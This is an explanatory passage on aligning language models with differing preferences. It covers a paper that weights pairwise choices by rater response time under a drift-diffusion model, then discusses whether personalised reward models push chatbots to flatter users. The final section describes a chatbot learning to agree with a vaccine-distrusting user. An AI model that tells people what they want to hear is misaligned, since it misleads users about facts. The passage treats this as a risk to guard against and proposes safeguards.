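A developer who decides to follow the population's average preference still has to measure it, but anonymous choices don't show how strongly people feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also uses the time each rater takes to choose, which it interprets with the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology. In this model, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches one of two boundaries, at b for one option and −b for the other. The average rate of build-up, v, is the difference in value between the options, so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster.

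Suppose 70% of customers slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants (v = 0.5), 30% strongly want to (v = −1.5), and b is 1. A customer chooses the answer that doesn't mention the grants with probability σ(2bv), which is 73% in the first group and 5% in the second. That answer wins 53% of the votes. But the average v is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.10, so the answer that mentions the grants has the higher average value. The second group also decides in about two-thirds of the time the first group takes.

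The method counts each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that is large for quick decisions and close to zero for slow ones. The paper proves that the average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the average v when b is known. When b is unknown, response times can also be used to estimate it. Each person needs to make only one choice and can remain anonymous.

In the test on real people, 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. The method recovered the direction of the average preference with a similarity of about 0.998 (1 is perfect), compared with about 0.994 for choices alone. Both are very accurate, so the practical gain was small. The method would be harder to apply to comparisons of AI responses, because raters spend much of their time reading, and the technical vaccine answer may take longer to read. The paper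 discusses a correction for time not spent deciding. The method assumes that all raters are equally cautious, but a careful rater with a strong preference could look like a hasty one with a weak preference.

Response times can be used to estimate the raters' average preference. If raters' choices depend on guesses about who is asking, the estimate averages over those guesses too, so this method is better suited to disagreement caused by different values than to disagreement caused by hidden assumptions.

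### Whether personalisation flatters users

A serious objection to personalised reward models is that they could teach a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear. A user who distrusts vaccines may prefer answers that support that view. A reward model trained on this user's choices could learn to reward such answers, and the vector it uses to represent the user would not distinguish a preference for plain language from a preference for agreement.

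A personalised reward model can learn each user's particular mistakes, and it may receive no correction from people who know better. Pooled models also learn from approval, so they can flatter people too, but they can only learn what pleases raters in general.

A stronger reply is to limit what personalisation can change. The developer can split the reward into a shared part that scores accuracy and safety and a personal part that covers only matters such as length, tone and technical level:

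r_user(x, y) = r_shared(x, y) + Σ w_b × R_b(x, y)

The basis rewards R_b then do not depend on whether a claim is true. This works only if the two parts stay separate in practice. An answer can mislead by what it leaves out, and a user who always wants short answers may stop seeing caveats.

Conditioning on a stated fact about the reader reduces the risk further, because the model doesn't learn from that user's approval. Raters judge which answer would serve a lay reader, and they can prefer one that corrects a mistake. But a stated fact can still lead to flattery if it describes an opinion, such as the user's distrust of vaccines. Before release, a developer can ask the chatbot the same factual questions under many different user profiles and check that the wording changes while the claims stay the same.
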